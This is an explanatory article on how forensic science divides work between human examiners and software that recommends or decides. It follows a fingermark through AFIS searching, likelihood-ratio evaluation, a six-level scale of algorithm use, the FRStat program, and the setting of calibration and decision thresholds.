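# Human-in-the-loop and fully automated decisions in forensic science

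## Forensic evaluation and the difference between recommending and deciding

Forensic science uses scientific methods to answer questions in criminal investigations and trials. In much of this work, a practitioner (usually called an examiner or analyst) compares a trace, which is material of unknown origin such as a fingermark on a window frame, with a reference item, which is material of known origin such as a suspect's fingerprints. In the last step, called forensic evaluation, the practitioner judges how strongly the findings support one explanation of the trace over another.

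Software now does much of this work, either by recommending or by deciding. A recommending system gives its output to a practitioner, who decides what to report or do. When a system decides, its output takes effect or goes into a report without human review of the individual case. Police forces and laboratories use both kinds of system, and sometimes use the same program in both ways. Following a single fingermark from a burglary to a verdict makes it easier to see where each occurs.

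### A fingermark on its way to court

The burglar in this example climbed through a kitchen window. A crime scene examiner decides which surfaces to treat, brings up a mark on the frame with powder, photographs it and lifts it. This work is physical, and software is little used except for handling the images.

A fingerprint examiner first has to decide whether the mark in the image holds enough detail to search, since marks from crime scenes are often smudged or incomplete. Software can also do this step. *NIST scientists develop algorithm that automates key step in fingerprint analysis*, a 2017 news report from Biometric Update, describes an algorithm that gauges how much useful information a mark contains. Another program, LQMetrics, rates a print image from 0 to 100. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports that Gardner and colleagues ran LQMetrics on 376 test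 prints that the Houston Forensic Science Center had inserted into casework as blind tests. They sorted the scores into "Good" (above 65), "Bad" (45 to 65) and "Ugly" (below 45). Houston's examiners made their own decisions about which prints to search, but a laboratory that discarded every "Ugly" mark without an examiner seeing it would be using the scores to decide. A laboratory might want to do this because of the volume of work. CSAFE counted 20,494 print samples that 17 Houston examiners processed in 2018.

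A mark that passes goes to an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), a database of prints with a search program. The program locates features such as the points where ridges end or divide, compares them with the stored prints, and gives each comparison a score for similarity. It then lists the highest-scoring prints as candidates. Nobody could search a national database by eye, so the open question has been how much human help the program needs. Police have long run searches of full sets of ten fingerprints "lights-out", meaning without human intervention. For crime scene marks, Dvornychenko, Meagher and Garris concluded in *Characterization of Latent Print "Lights-Out" Modes for Automated Fingerprint Identification Systems (AFIS)* that lights-out searching was "not entirely" possible, though expert effort could be greatly reduced. *Defining AFIS Latent Print "Lights-Out"* (Meagher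 and Dvornychenko, 2011) describes seven tiers of increasing automation.

An examiner then compares the mark with the candidates, looking for agreement and disagreement in the ridge detail, and forms a conclusion. A colleague may verify it. According to *Welcome to the latent print examination process map*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion in some agencies but not in others. In a flow chart of the same process published by NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, agency policy determines whether anyone verifies the conclusion at all.

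A comparison can produce a false association, which links the trace to a source it did not come from, or a missed association, which fails to link it to its true source. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports rates for both, from a test in which 156 practising examiners each received 100 pairs of prints from searches of the FBI's database. When the prints came from different sources, 0.2% of responses were false identifications. When they came from the same source, 4.2% were wrong exclusions, 17.5% were inconclusive, and in 15.8% the examiner found the mark to be of no value, so a third of these responses reached no conclusion. One participant made most of the false identifications, so the 0.2% rate is a poor guide to any particular examiner. No second examiner repeated a false identification, but examiners did repeat 15% of the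 wrong exclusions. Independent verification would therefore probably catch a larger share of false associations than of missed ones.

### Weighing the findings

Agreement between the mark and a candidate's print is a finding. Its value depends on how often such agreement would turn up if somebody else had left the mark. Evaluation therefore needs propositions, the competing explanations that the practitioner weighs the findings against. H1 might be "this man left the mark" and H2 "an unknown person left it". SWGDAM (2025), the working group behind much US guidance on DNA analysis, uses the same labels and notes that people often think of H1 as the prosecutor's proposition and H2 as the defence's. The likelihood ratio (LR) is

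LR = P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)

where E stands for the findings and P(E|H1) is the probability of obtaining them if H1 is true. An LR above 1 supports H1, an LR below 1 supports H2, and an LR of exactly 1 is no help to anyone.

A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024) works through a real case. Police saw somebody throw a bag of heroin from a car, arrested the three occupants, and found DNA matching one of them, Mr J, on the bag. The men denied handling it and said the officer who collected it must have transferred the DNA. Using published studies of touched objects, the scientist put the probability of finding Mr J's DNA if he had handled the bag at 0.3. If the men's account was true, the finding required four things to happen: Mr J's DNA reached the officer's hand during the arrest (0.5), moved to the outside of the officer's glove (0.2), and moved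 on to the bag (0.01), and the person who really handled the bag left no detectable DNA (0.7). The product of these probabilities is 0.0007. Dividing 0.3 by 0.0007 gives about 430, which the scientist reported as "in the order of 400".

A program could do the arithmetic instantly, but choosing the inputs is harder. The scientist conceded in the case notes that little published data supported the 0.01. If the figure had been 0.05, the LR would have dropped to about 86. For this reason, ENFSI advises practitioners to try alternative values.

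Under Bayes' rule, an LR of 400 multiplies the odds that Mr J handled the bag by 400, starting from whatever odds the fact-finder (the judge or jury) held beforehand. If the other evidence put those odds at 1 to 1,000, they become 400 to 1,000, a probability of about 29%. Reading the LR to mean that Mr J is 400 times more likely to have handled the bag than not is the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, includes a standard paragraph that experts can put in their reports to guard against this mistake.

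An AFIS score is not an LR either. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* (Morrison, 2022) explains that the top of the ratio measures how similar the mark and the print are, while the bottom measures how typical the mark is of the relevant population. An AFIS score measures only similarity. NIST (2025) suggests assessing typicality by searching a large, representative database. If many non-matching prints also score high, the features are not very specific. Organisations often use a cruder method and set a threshold score above which the program reports a match. Lowering the threshold reduces missed associations but increases false ones.

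Some forensic disciplines rely on software to weigh evidence more than others do. According to Morrison, DNA laboratories widely adopted statistical models and likelihood ratios in the 1990s, and a minority of voice specialists have followed since about 2000, but in many other branches practitioners' use of likelihood ratios was still near zero in 2022. Even in the largely automated evaluation that he favours, a person has to judge whether the data represent the relevant population and the conditions of the case. The person makes this judgement before analysing the items, so they cannot know in which direction it will shift the result.

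The practitioner then writes the report. ENFSI offers a verbal scale on which an LR between 100 and 1,000 is "moderately strong support" and one above a million is "extremely strong support". Fingerprint examiners have usually reported an "identification", which is more absolute. ENFSI observes that this goes beyond an assessment of the findings, and Morrison calls such conclusions logically flawed because they assign a probability of 1 to a common source. The Forensic Science Regulator prefers a calculated LR where the data allow one, and wants any categorical opinion to come with a statement of its uncertainty. Software can print the LR and the matching phrase, but someone must still take responsibility for the opinion, and under the Regulator's guidance only an authorised practitioner should present it.

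The fact-finder decides the verdict. A mark on a window frame may well be the defendant's, but the defendant may have left it while cleaning the window. Forensic practitioners separate the question of who left a trace (source level) from what that person was doing (activity level) and whether it was a crime (offence level), and guilt is outside their remit. Kotsoglou and Oswald (2020), in *The long arm of the algorithm*, apply the same principle to software, arguing that the law gives certain people, not algorithms, the authority to decide.

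### Leads and evidence

Before there is a defendant, police mostly want a lead. In investigative use, the practitioner starts with the findings and looks for explanations. ENFSI gives the example of a shoe mark that suggests a particular Nike model in size 47.5. This is useful to a detective, but the Forensic Science Regulator is explicit that an investigative opinion carries no indication of probative value. In evaluative use, the practitioner starts with the propositions and assesses how far the findings support one over the other.

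A program can be acceptable for generating leads but not for providing evidence. *Digital transformation risk management in forensic science laboratories* (Casey and Souvignet, 2020) cites an independent study of six trials of live face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police. People reviewed 46 of the software's matches, and only eight were confirmed as correct, for example by an identity check in the street. The study appeared in 2019 and doesn't show how accurate current software is. Software with that record might still be defensible as a source of leads if officers confirm identity before doing anything else and the force accepts the harm to people it stops by mistake, but its matches would be worthless as proof that a defendant is the person on film.

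Leads can also become evidence. Kotsoglou and Oswald discuss a Florida case, *Lynch*, in which an analyst judged whether a face match was the right individual and passed the information to the detective. Such a result can lead to an arrest and prosecution while other people whom the system flagged with less certainty are overlooked. Searching a very large database adds another difficulty, because it picks out the people who look most like the trace, including lookalikes who had nothing to do with it. When a practitioner already knows the database result, ENFSI suggests that another practitioner who has not seen it should assign the probabilities.

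### One program, both arrangements

The ten-finger searches mentioned earlier show that whether a system recommends or decides depends little on the software. In the process NIST describes, a central AFIS receives an arrested person's prints, extracts the features, runs the search and makes an automatic hit or no-hit decision. The record is updated accordingly without human review, so the system is deciding. If a court later wants testimony about the record, an examiner compares all the fingerprints, confirms that they come from the same person, writes a report and testifies. The earlier match then serves as a recommendation, although the program is the same.

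Even a system that only recommends will decide some things. An examiner given a candidate list reviews only the prints on it, so if the true source's print ranks one place below the cut-off, the association is missed and no human has the chance to correct the error. Knorr and Davis, in *Next Generation Identification system*, report that as the FBI's matching algorithm became more accurate, examiners compared fewer candidates per search. Comparing fewer candidates saves time and is sensible if the true source nearly always ranks near the top, but it leaves more of the excluding to the program.

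### What "automated" leaves open

Calling a system "automated" does not settle any of this. Michelet, Breitinger and Horsman (2023), in *Automation for digital forensics*, found no established definition of the word in their field, which examines computers, phones and other devices. They identified three attempts that came closest. Jarrett and Choo described automation as the use of computers "to automate" the handling of information, which is circular. Borhaug required a system that can operate without human intervention, which would exclude most of what laboratories use. Bollé and colleagues included any system that performs a process "instead of a person" to address forensic questions.

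Michelet and colleagues proposed their own definition of automation, as software or hardware that makes a task more efficient, reliable or transparent "by reducing or removing the need for human engagement". This covers both systems that recommend, which reduce human engagement, and systems that decide, which remove it. The researchers acknowledge that it also covers nearly every tool in the field, even a program that displays the data embedded in a photograph. One of the three French practitioners they interviewed described automation more narrowly, as repetitive tasks done by machine "without any human in the equation".

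Known-file filtering, a routine step in examining a disk, combines deciding and recommending, though people would generally call the whole step automated. A tool computes a hash (a short code that identifies a file's exact contents) for every file and checks it against a database. The tool removes files listed as harmless from the examination without anyone opening them, and sends files listed as illegal material to an investigator. It therefore decides to exclude the first group but only recommends that the investigator review the second group.

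A scale may be more useful than a definition. Michelet and colleagues place tools on a spectrum from calculators and hex editors to an autonomous investigation, in which a system receives the data and the criminal charge and returns a finished report for the prosecutor. They thought this unlikely, but they were writing just after ChatGPT appeared, so their forecast now deserves some caution. They also cite a six-level scale by Swofford and Champod, which sorts systems by how much an algorithm contributes to the conclusion.

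### What each arrangement gains and costs

Laboratories usually automate to save time, since machines can keep processing evidence overnight and at weekends. However, Michelet and colleagues warn that examiners sometimes take longer to assess a tool's results than to do the task by hand.

Consistency is a better argument, but a program that treats every case alike will also repeat its mistakes. Casey and Souvignet describe a scenario, drawn from their experience of laboratories, in which a few DNA instruments ran on computers with slightly non-standard hardware. The computers made read errors, the instruments used the wrong reference data in some cases, and the laboratory had to repeat the analyses.

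Casey and Souvignet conclude from the errors of automated systems that there must be a human in the loop, meaning a person who can accept, change or reject each output before it takes effect. Morrison objects to one common version of this, in which a practitioner combines the system's output with other impressions to form a subjective judgement. He thinks the technology then gives the result a false appearance of scientific validity. The disagreement is partly empirical, since a laboratory can test the system with and without its practitioner on the same samples of known origin and compare the errors.

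Accountability is harder to test. An officer who stops someone because of a face match did not choose the match threshold. Kotsoglou and Oswald doubt that the officer's presence is much of a safeguard when other people have built the trade-off between errors into the tool. They argue that at trial the defence must learn how the identification came about, which other matches the police disregarded, and the system's error rates.

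A system that makes decisions is not necessarily harder to challenge than a person. Morrison points out that practitioners' explanations of how they reached a conclusion may not reflect how they actually reached it. A developer can describe a measurement and a statistical model in detail and share the data behind them, though developers do not always do so. Many commercial tools in digital forensics are closed-source, and an examiner who relies on one may be unable to tell a court exactly what it did.

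## Six levels of algorithm use, from none to algorithm only

Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, describe six levels of algorithm use for pattern evidence such as fingerprints. The scale runs from Level 0, where an examiner compares the prints entirely by eye, to Level 5, where a program compares them and reports its own result. The four levels in between divide the work between examiner and program in different ways. Swofford and Champod borrowed the format from the engineering body SAE International, whose six levels of driving automation run from an ordinary car to one that needs no driver. They use "algorithm" for anything from a statistical model to a simple decision rule, and assume that it has already been validated.

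| Level | Practitioner's role | Algorithm's role | How conflicts are settled | Basis of the reported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No algorithm | Evaluates the findings | None | No conflict can arise | Practitioner's opinion |
| 1. Algorithm assistance | Evaluates the findings | Optional aid, after the opinion | Practitioner's discretion | Practitioner's opinion |
| 2. Algorithm quality control | Evaluates the findings | Compulsory check, after the opinion | Written procedure | Practitioner's opinion, supported by the algorithm |
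| 3. Algorithm informed evaluation | Evaluates with the algorithm's output in hand | Runs before the opinion and informs it | Written procedure | Algorithm's output, supported by the practitioner |
| 4. Algorithm dominated evaluation | Checks that the algorithm suits the case and runs correctly | Evaluates the findings | Written procedure | Algorithm's output |
| 5. Algorithm only | None | Evaluates the findings | No conflict can arise | Algorithm's output |

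In 2021 the vast majority of practitioners outside DNA analysis worked at Level 0. Using an AFIS does not move a laboratory above Level 0, because the system only finds candidates and the examiner evaluates them. Fingerprint examiners at this level often take no measurements, and most have no detailed standard for how much agreement is enough. Poland, however, requires a minimum of 10 to 12 matching minutiae (points where a ridge ends or divides), which can be too rigid when a mark shows a rare combination of features, according to the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*.

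### Order, dependence and disagreement

A laboratory's level depends on when it runs the algorithm, how much the reported result relies on the output, and what the laboratory does when the output differs from the examiner's conclusion.

At Levels 1 and 2 the examiner reaches an opinion before seeing the algorithm's output, so agreement between the two gives the opinion some support. At Level 3 the examiner sees the output first, and agreement may only reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when one's own examination should have led to a different conclusion. The advantage of Level 3 is that the examiner can use the output while weighing the mark, which Level 2 doesn't allow.

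One can judge how far a result depends on the algorithm by asking what would be left if a court excluded it. Swofford and Champod expect little change at Level 1, where the output never reaches the report. They think the examiner's evidence would probably survive at Levels 2 and 3 but might well not survive at Level 4, and that almost nothing would remain at Level 5. Their account of Level 3 is not quite consistent, because they list the algorithm's output as the basis of the conclusion but also describe it as one of many factors in the examiner's opinion. A laboratory that adopts Level 3 would need to tell the court which it means.

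At Level 1, the examiner decides how to handle a disagreement with the algorithm and need not explain ignoring its output. At Levels 2 to 4, a written procedure governs disagreements. Swofford and Champod leave it to the laboratory to decide whether the examiner's conclusion or the algorithm's output should prevail, and point to a protocol by Montani and colleagues as a reasonable model.

At Levels 1 to 3 the algorithm recommends, and at Level 5 it decides. Level 4 is harder to classify, because the examiner can refuse to apply the algorithm to an unsuitable mark but cannot replace its answer.

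### A borderline mark at each level

Suppose the mark from the kitchen window is smudged. The examiner finds nine features that correspond with the suspect's print and considers them enough for an association. The laboratory's algorithm produces a ratio of 4, and the laboratory treats anything under 10 as too weak.

At Level 1 the examiner may never run the algorithm. If they do and see the result of 4, they might ask a colleague for a second opinion or report the association anyway. The court hears only the examiner's conclusion.

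At Level 2 the examiner has to run the algorithm, and if its result conflicts with the examiner's association, the laboratory cannot report that association without further steps. The procedure might require the laboratory to send the mark to another examiner or report it as inconclusive. If the laboratory keeps both results, the defence can later find out that they conflicted.

Level 3 has almost the same formal rule. The algorithm's output must meet the laboratory's criteria, and the examiner must support it. But the examiner sees the algorithm's output of 4 before forming an opinion. They may look again at the ninth feature, decide it was a smudge, and agree with the algorithm. Whether or not they are right, the disagreement disappears before anyone can record it.

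At Level 4 the examiner checks that the mark is one the algorithm can handle and that the procedure was followed, and the laboratory reports the conclusion the algorithm supports. An examiner who strongly disagreed with the output could still declare the mark unsuitable, so the laboratory should fix its suitability criteria before anyone sees the output. At Level 5 the program issues the result and no examiner gives a second opinion. Swofford and Champod consider this impractical for partial and degraded marks and would confine it to good-quality samples such as ten-finger prints.

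The opposite conflict arises when the examiner sees too little for an association but the algorithm would have produced 400. A laboratory that runs the algorithm only after an opinion of association will never discover this. Used this way, Level 2 guards against false associations but not missed ones. In the test of 156 examiners described earlier, false identifications were much rarer than wrong exclusions, so the check covers the rarer error, although that error is usually more damaging for a defendant.

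### The advice to start at Level 1

Swofford and Champod advise a laboratory to choose a target level, begin with a short pilot at Level 1, and move up one level at a time. For fingerprints, they recommend Level 2 or 3 as the target. They think Level 4 is technically possible but would unsettle many examiners, because the available algorithms leave out some features that examiners use.

Even before the pilot, they want the laboratory to have education, training, written protocols, validation, verification, competency tests and continuing monitoring in place. Verification here means showing that an already validated algorithm works with the laboratory's own staff and procedures.

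They concede that, on scientific grounds alone, laboratories should move quickly to the higher levels, where results are more consistent. Their reasons for going slowly mostly concern examiners and courts. Examiners are more likely to accept an algorithm if they can still express an opinion, and they need less statistical training at Levels 2 and 3 than at Level 4. Courts get some empirical support for an opinion they would otherwise have to take on trust, and are less likely to face a long dispute over whether to admit the algorithm.

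This last advantage also has a drawback. If courts pay little attention to the algorithm because the examiner's opinion is still the official basis of the conclusion, they may also overlook its faults.

### FRStat and the level laboratories use now

The US Army Criminal Investigation Laboratory (USACIL) has gone further than other American fingerprint laboratories. Swofford and Champod (2022), in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, write that it stopped using the term "identification" in 2015 and began to report in terms of probability, at first without any software. In March 2017, after a two-month trial, its examiners started using the program FRStat in casework. Koertner (2025), in *FRStat*, describes the program and its reception from the viewpoint of a USACIL examiner who helped introduce it.

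The examiner first marks the corresponding minutiae on both images. FRStat measures how each pair differs in position and angle, and combines the differences into one similarity score. It then compares that score with two sets of scores, one from about 2,000 pairs of prints that share a source and one from about 2,000 pairs that do not. It uses separate sets for each number of minutiae from 5 to 15, because a close fit is more likely to occur by chance on five minutiae than on fifteen. Examiners never mark a point in exactly the same place twice, so the program also varies the markings at random and reports the lower end of a 99% confidence interval.

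An early form of the FRStat report stated that the correspondence was about 96,000 times more probable if the same source had made both impressions. Neumann, who had developed an earlier fingerprint model at the UK's Forensic Science Service, objected that FRStat had "a feel of a likelihood ratio". USACIL replied that it had never claimed to be reporting one, but it consulted independent statisticians and changed the wording. The newer version in Koertner's example states that the correspondence is higher than in 89% of same-source impressions and lower than in 0.71% of different-source ones.

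Dividing 89 by 0.71 gives about 125, which a reader might mistake for an LR. It isn't one, because each percentage covers all the pairs on one side of the score. For continuous measurements, as Morrison explains, an LR compares the heights of the two probability curves at the measured value, which can give a very different number. The new wording describes the calculation more accurately, but it leaves the fact-finder with two figures and no instructions for combining them.

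USACIL's examiners run FRStat, which Koertner calls the "icing on the cake", after they have reached an opinion of association. The laboratory's reports explain that a result of 10 or more indicates a positive association. This puts the laboratory at about Level 2, though the fit isn't perfect because the report gives the program's figures as the result, while testimony stresses the examiner's full traditional comparison.

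Koertner had given more than 40 presentations, and over 80 other forensic providers had received the program, but by April 2025 none of them had used it in casework. USACIL's own examiners had testified about it only eight times by February 2025. Cole and Sola (2025), in *First impressions matter*, report that an AFIS vendor has begun to present work on building a statistical model into its software, though users cannot yet run it. Level 0 remains normal for evaluation in American fingerprint laboratories, even those that use software heavily at other stages. For example, NIST has released OpenLQM, a new version of the LQMetric quality program, to help examiners sort large numbers of marks.

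### Why examiners hold back

Some of USACIL's own examiners disliked FRStat at first, either because they could not see how a 15-point association could produce a ratio of only 10 or because they felt that managers trusted the score more than their opinion. One objected that the score implied "a chance that I could be wrong". According to Koertner, most came to accept FRStat after statistics courses, practice in mock trials and clear support from management. Examiners in other laboratories complained that it took too long, gave slightly different results each time and had no official technical support.

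Swofford and Champod compare such reactions with algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies predicting outcomes such as academic results and parole violations, and found that statistical methods consistently beat skilled people. Grove and colleagues later combined 136 studies and found statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average, but clinicians mostly continued to trust their own judgement.

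Later experiments help to explain why. Dietvorst and colleagues paid people to make accurate forecasts and found that those who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also watched it outperform a human. In experiments by Arkes and colleagues, people with expertise were more confident but did worse, because they were less likely to follow a simple decision rule. Rewards for accuracy also made people use the rule less. But Logg and colleagues found that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, while experienced forecasters discounted it and were less accurate as a result.

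Swofford and Champod base their remedy on a second study by Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Their adjustments often made the forecasts worse, but the researchers argued that overall error could still fall because more people would use the algorithm. The study is the best experimental support for leaving the examiner some influence, as Levels 2 and 3 do.

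The research applies less clearly to fingerprints. Aversion is a mistake only if the algorithm is better than the person, and a program can pass validation without being better than an examiner. Koertner reports that FRStat's specificity in validation was often above 99%, meaning that it wrongly supported an association for fewer than 1% of different-source pairs, but this figure does not compare FRStat with examiners on the same marks. FRStat also depends on the examiner to mark the features, and it ignores the overall pattern, the type of each minutia and the number of ridges between them. An examiner who gives it limited weight may therefore be right to do so.

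Attitude is only one obstacle. Swofford and Champod report that in an earlier survey, about a third of the fingerprint examiners who reported categorical conclusions were receptive to reporting probabilities but hesitated to start. Cole and Sola interviewed 21 people from laboratories, universities, government and industry, who described more practical problems. Researchers struggle to obtain fingerprints because governments guard their databases and NIST withdrew an older research set over doubts about the donors' consent. One researcher has suggested using koala prints instead. AFIS vendors see little profit in a statistical model that their customers aren't asking for, and laboratories are reluctant to be the first to adopt one. The UK's Forensic Science Service had a model close to market when it closed, but intellectual property problems prevented the developers from taking the model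 with them.

Cole and Sola deliberately set practitioner resistance aside and interviewed people who were broadly sympathetic to statistics, so their interviews cannot show which obstacle matters most. They do show that a laboratory might have no suitable product to buy even if its examiners were willing to use one.

### How much judgement should remain

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the US president, made the strongest official call for automation in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). It wanted objective methods that could be performed by an automated system or by "human examiners exercising little or no judgment", arguing that human judgement brings more error, bias and variation between examiners. Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* notes that the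 council wanted NIST to lead the conversion of fingermark, firearm and complex DNA mixture analysis into objective methods.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* provides good evidence of this variation. Examiners who were given the same prints a second time repeated 89.1% of their individualizations (decisions that two prints share a source) and 90.1% of their exclusions. About one decision in ten changed even though the prints had not. A program with fixed inputs and settings can avoid this, but it may be consistently wrong. PCAST held that nothing can substitute for an empirical demonstration of accuracy, so an algorithm without good test results fails PCAST's standard, as would an examiner without them.

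Swofford and Champod call it irresponsible and impractical to jump hastily from no algorithm to the complete automation that PCAST envisioned. Their disagreement with PCAST is smaller than this suggests, because PCAST also wrote that subjective methods could "evolve into" objective ones, which leaves room for a gradual approach.

Morrison opposes moving one level at a time. He wants to replace perception and subjective judgement with relevant data, measurements and statistical models, all tested under casework conditions. This is closest to Level 4 on the six-level scale, since he would keep a person to judge whether the data suit the case. He draws on the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn to argue that laboratories must adopt the new methods and the thinking behind them together, because partial changes may look like progress but leave the old way of working in place. He points out that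 in a 2019 survey, most voice specialists who reported using automatic systems still combined them with their own listening and judgement.

USACIL's record gives Morrison some support. Eight years after FRStat entered casework, its examiners were still using it as a check on an opinion they had already formed. But Swofford and Champod regard Level 2 as an acceptable target for fingerprints, so by their standard the laboratory had reached an acceptable level. Most other laboratories have taken neither the small step nor the large one, which is a problem for both sides. Morrison accepts that practitioners cannot switch without suitable software, data and training. He plans to work with the few who are willing and let their example spread, which in practice is also gradual, but he would have those few go straight to the full method.

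Many practitioners say that training and experience are enough to support a conclusion. According to PCAST, some commentators on its 2016 report questioned whether a method needs empirical evidence to establish its validity. Experience teaches examiners to notice things that current programs leave out, and a person may cope better with a mark unlike any in the program's data. But examiners rarely learn the true source of a mark in casework, so they can repeat a mistake for years without knowing it. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* cites a survey in which Murrie and colleagues asked 183 forensic examiners about error rates in their disciplines, and 79% could not name a source for their estimates. The best argument for examiners' skill is their low rate of false identifications in controlled tests, which is the kind of evidence PCAST asked for.

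Osborne, who researches cognitive bias at New Zealand's public health and forensic science institute, argues in her 2026 article *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence* that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. A scientist may approve an output without understanding it, or a polished summary may sway a reviewer. Osborne wants reviewers to have the ability, authority, time, training and information to challenge the tool. She also worries that people stop looking closely at a system that is usually right and gradually lose the expertise needed to notice its errors.

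Her article is an opinion piece and reports no measurements of this loss. If she is right, however, the loss counts against an assumption behind Swofford and Champod's staged approach, that examiners will gain knowledge of the algorithm and trust in it as they move up the levels. At Level 4, examiners no longer form their own opinions about marks, and new recruits might never learn to. The level also reveals little about how good the oversight is. At Level 2, one examiner may have an hour and a manager's backing to dispute a result, while another has five minutes and a backlog. A laboratory could test its own oversight by planting cases in which the algorithm's output is known to be wrong and counting how many its examiners catch.

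## How a score becomes a decision, and who sets the threshold

In its reports, USACIL treats an FRStat result of 10 or more as a positive association. Someone had to choose that threshold, and anyone who uses software to reach a conclusion has to choose one too or accept someone else's.

A practitioner or program measures features of the trace and the reference item, and a comparison program turns the measurements into a score. Calibration converts the score into a likelihood ratio (LR). The prior odds express how likely the association was on the other evidence alone, and multiplying them by the LR gives the posterior odds. Somebody then compares the posterior odds with a threshold and decides. Applying a threshold directly to the score or the LR skips some of these steps and hides some of what the decision depends on.

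### From score to likelihood ratio

Suppose a program compares the mark from the kitchen window with the suspect's print and returns a score of 62. To calibrate the score, developers need two sets of scores like FRStat's, one from same-source pairs and one from different-source pairs, collected under conditions like those of the case. They fit a curve to each set. If the height at 62 is 0.04 on the same-source curve and 0.0001 on the different-source curve, the LR is 0.04 / 0.0001, or 400. These figures are invented, but the method is common. Calibration cannot restore information that the score left out, such as how common the features are.

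A well-calibrated system neither overstates nor understates the evidence. Suppose a system is tested on 10,000 same-source pairs and 10,000 different-source pairs, and it gives 800 of the same-source pairs an LR of about 400. It should then give that LR to about two of the different-source pairs. If it gives it to 20 of them, the evidence supports an LR of only 40, and the system is overstating it tenfold. The same system might still discriminate very well, meaning that same-source pairs nearly always get higher LRs than different-source pairs, but a defendant would still face exaggerated evidence.

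### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Researchers in speaker recognition introduced a measure that covers both discrimination and calibration, the log-likelihood-ratio cost or Cllr. To calculate it, they run a system on pairs of known origin and penalise each LR according to how far it points in the wrong direction:

Cllr = ½ × [ (1/N₁) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRᵢ) + (1/N₂) Σ log₂(1 + LRⱼ) ]

The left-hand sum runs over the N₁ pairs for which H1 is true (same source) and the right-hand sum over the N₂ pairs for which H2 is true (different sources). An LR of 1 adds exactly 1 to either sum, so a system that always outputs 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0. The penalty for a misleading result grows with its strength. For a different-source pair, an LR of 2 adds about 1.6, an LR of 100 adds 6.7 and an LR of a million adds 19.9.

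Researchers can also split Cllr into a part due to imperfect discrimination and a part due to poor calibration. An algorithm called "pool adjacent violators" adjusts the LRs to be as well calibrated as possible on the test data without reversing their order. The Cllr of the adjusted LRs, called Cllr-min, is the discrimination part, and the rest of the original Cllr is the calibration part. The calibration part does not show whether the LRs overstate or understate the strength of the evidence, or for which kind of pair.

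It is much less clear what counts as a good Cllr between 0 and 1. In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated and semi-automated LR systems, of which 80 reported a Cllr. Values for the best model on each dataset ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 in speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.662 in face comparison. A value above 1 means that the system did worse than one that always gives an LR of 1. Values for materials such as glass and paint were mostly below 0.4, and those for signatures were around 0.6, which fits the greater difficulty of comparing signatures. But the results depended so heavily on the test data that the review found no value that could be called good in general.

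A court told that a system has a Cllr of 0.3 therefore learns little unless it also knows what data the developers used. Two systems can be compared fairly only on the same data, so van Lierop and colleagues call for public benchmark datasets. Forensic DNA analysis would be hard to include at present because none of its publications in the review reported a Cllr, even though it had the third-largest number of publications.

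Cllr also gives equal weight to LRs that wrongly support H1 and LRs that wrongly support H2. Van Lierop and colleagues note that this may not be appropriate in forensic work. Anyone who acts on an LR will usually consider one mistake worse than the other, and has to say by how much.

### The decision rule

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, measures how undesirable an outcome is as a loss. Let F be the loss from a false association, M the loss from a missed one, and p the probability that the two items share a source, given all the evidence. Correct decisions cost nothing. Someone who associates the items has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and someone who does not has an expected loss of p × M. Associating them is the better choice if

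(1 − p) × F < p × M

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × M gives

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is now the posterior odds, which equal the LR multiplied by the prior odds. The rule is therefore to associate only if

LR × prior odds > loss from a false association / loss from a missed association

If both mistakes are equally bad, the loss ratio is 1 and any probability above 50% is enough. In *Decisionalizing the problem of reliance on expert and machine evidence*, Biedermann and Lau take a higher ratio from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. A ratio of 10 requires a probability above 10/11, or about 91%. Blackstone was writing about verdicts, so Biedermann and Lau use his maxim only to give an idea of scale.

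Suppose a laboratory considers a false association 100 times worse than a missed one, and its software reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000. Whether the laboratory should associate the mark with the suspect still depends on the prior odds.

| Prior odds | Posterior odds with an LR of 1,000,000 | Associate at a loss ratio of 100? | LR the laboratory would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:100,000 | 10:1 | No | Above 10,000,000 |
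| 1:10,000 | 100:1 | Tied | Above 1,000,000 |
| 1:100 | 10,000:1 | Yes | Above 10,000 |

Prior odds of 1:100,000 might suit a man police found only by searching a database, if about 100,000 other people in the city could have left the mark. Posterior odds of 10:1 mean that an association would be wrong in about one in eleven such cases, which is too often for a laboratory with these values. Prior odds of 1:100 might suit a man other evidence had already placed among about a hundred possible burglars. For him the risk of error would be about one in 10,000, even if the mark, the print and the software's output were identical in both cases.

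### What a fixed threshold takes for granted

If a laboratory considers a false association 100 times worse than a missed one, and reports an association whenever the likelihood ratio (LR) exceeds 1,000,000, it is acting as if the prior odds were 1:10,000 in every case. If the prior odds are really 1:100,000, it is acting as if a false association were only ten times worse. Many other combinations lead to the same threshold, so nobody can tell from the threshold alone what the laboratory assumed about the prior odds and the relative harm of the two errors, or whether it considered them at all.

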